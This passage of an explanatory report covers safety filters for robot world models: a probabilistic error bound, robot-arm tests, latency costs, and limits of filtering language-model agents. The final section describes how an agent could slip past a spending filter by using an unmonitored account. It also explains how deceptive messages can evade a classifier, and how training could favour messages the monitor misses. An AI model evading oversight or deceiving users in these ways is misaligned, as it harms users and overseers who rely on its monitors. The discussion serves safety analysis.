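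Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings they used for the real robot, the bound is 45% of steps in a very long run, with 75% confidence, and it is higher in shorter runs. The bound applies only to prediction error and does not limit the number of failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and they acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption.

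The empirical results are more encouraging. Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a Franka arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded successes and failures under each filter for 480 runs in total. With ordinary recordings, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi and Nakamura and colleagues' filter prevented few. When the world model received old images, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best filter.

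Replays do not show how a policy reacts to the filter's interventions. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model in a simulated task with a live policy, the new filter caused more unfinished attempts because the policy had not learned how to continue after an intervention. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these disturbances, but it often stalled the robot.

The new filter also reacts only after the model has made a visible error. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints in advance to leave a margin for model error, which they can do because they assume a bound on that error. No one has such a bound for a world model that predicts how sweets slide out of a bag.

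### Filter time for large models

On a powerful graphics processor, Cao and Bansal's filter took 39.6 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 17 to 18 for the other three. The search for the worst nearby state takes most of the extra time. This search optimizes at run time, but over possible errors in the next prediction instead of over future actions. The robot acts 15 times a second, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision, so the filter's average step fits. Cao and Bansal do not report its slowest step.

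Whether 40 milliseconds is a long time depends on the policy and the planner the filter replaces. Vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that turn images and spoken or written instructions into actions, take much longer per decision than the small networks in earlier sections. Planning through a world model can take longer still. A planner that tries 500 action sequences in each of ten rounds predicts 5,000 futures before the robot moves, while a latent filter predicts a single step.

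The planner and policy times in this table are assumptions chosen to illustrate the range:

| Planner | Policy | Filter | Share given back | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 ms | Latent filter, 40 ms | 0.4% | 1.4 times |
| 50 ms | 0.1 ms | Latent filter, 40 ms | 80% | 401 times |
| 10 s | 100 ms | Search through the world model, 10 s | 101% | 101 times |

In the first row, the filter adds negligible time compared with what the policy saves. The second row pairs the same filter with a small policy that replaced a fast planner, and the filter takes up most of the time saved. In the third row, the filter searches for a complete safe plan through the world model, as a predictive filter would. If this search needs as many predictions as the planner, the filtered policy is slower than the planner.

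Policies that output several actions at once complicate the comparison. If a policy takes 100 milliseconds to produce ten actions and the filter checks each one as the robot reaches it, the checks add 400 milliseconds in total, so the policy and filter together take five times as long as the policy alone. The robot can still meet its deadlines, because each check only has to finish before the next action.

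### Language-model agents and deception

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions such as sending a message, running a command or buying something. A filter can sit between the model and these actions, just as it can between a policy and a motor. The filter's guarantees depend on the rule it enforces.

Suppose an agent may spend €100. The filter keeps a running total and blocks any purchase that would take it over the limit. This hard constraint needs no neural network. But an agent can also sign a contract for €20 a month with a minimum term of a year. The first payment is within the limit, but the sixth exceeds it. Once the agent has signed, it is like the car that is too close to the wall to stop. A filter that counts the full €240 at signing would prevent this without planning, because the total of all commitments is a safety certificate and buying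 nothing is always a safe fallback.

The guarantee holds only if every purchase goes through the filter and the filter reads the contract correctly. If the agent can pay through an account that the filter does not monitor, the guarantee fails even if the filter's calculation is correct.

"Do not deceive the user" is much harder to enforce. A latent filter can learn to recognise a spill from labelled images because the spill is visible, but a deceptive message may look the same as an honest one. Whether "I have deleted the file" is true depends on what happened to the file, and even a true sentence can mislead a user who lacks some other fact. The filter's state would therefore have to include the relevant facts, what information the model had and what the user is likely to believe. To detect a deception that builds up over several messages, the filter would also need to predict how the user's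 beliefs change. Wabersich and Zeilinger's theorem requires a bound on the predictive model's error, and there is no obvious way to obtain one for a model of a person's beliefs.

An engineer could still have people label deceptive conversations and train a classifier to block similar messages. This would give a statistical result for the kind of conversation in the test data. If the classifier detects 99% of deceptive messages, about ten in a thousand of them get through. That proportion could rise if the engineer trains the agent with the filter on, since training may favour the deceptive messages that the classifier misses.

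A robot arm can often fall back on holding still, but a chatbot that stays silent can deceive the user, for example one who has asked whether a payment failed. Handing the conversation to a person may be safer if someone is available to answer. A filter can reduce how often a chatbot breaks a rule like the one against deception, but it cannot currently make such a rule a hard constraint.
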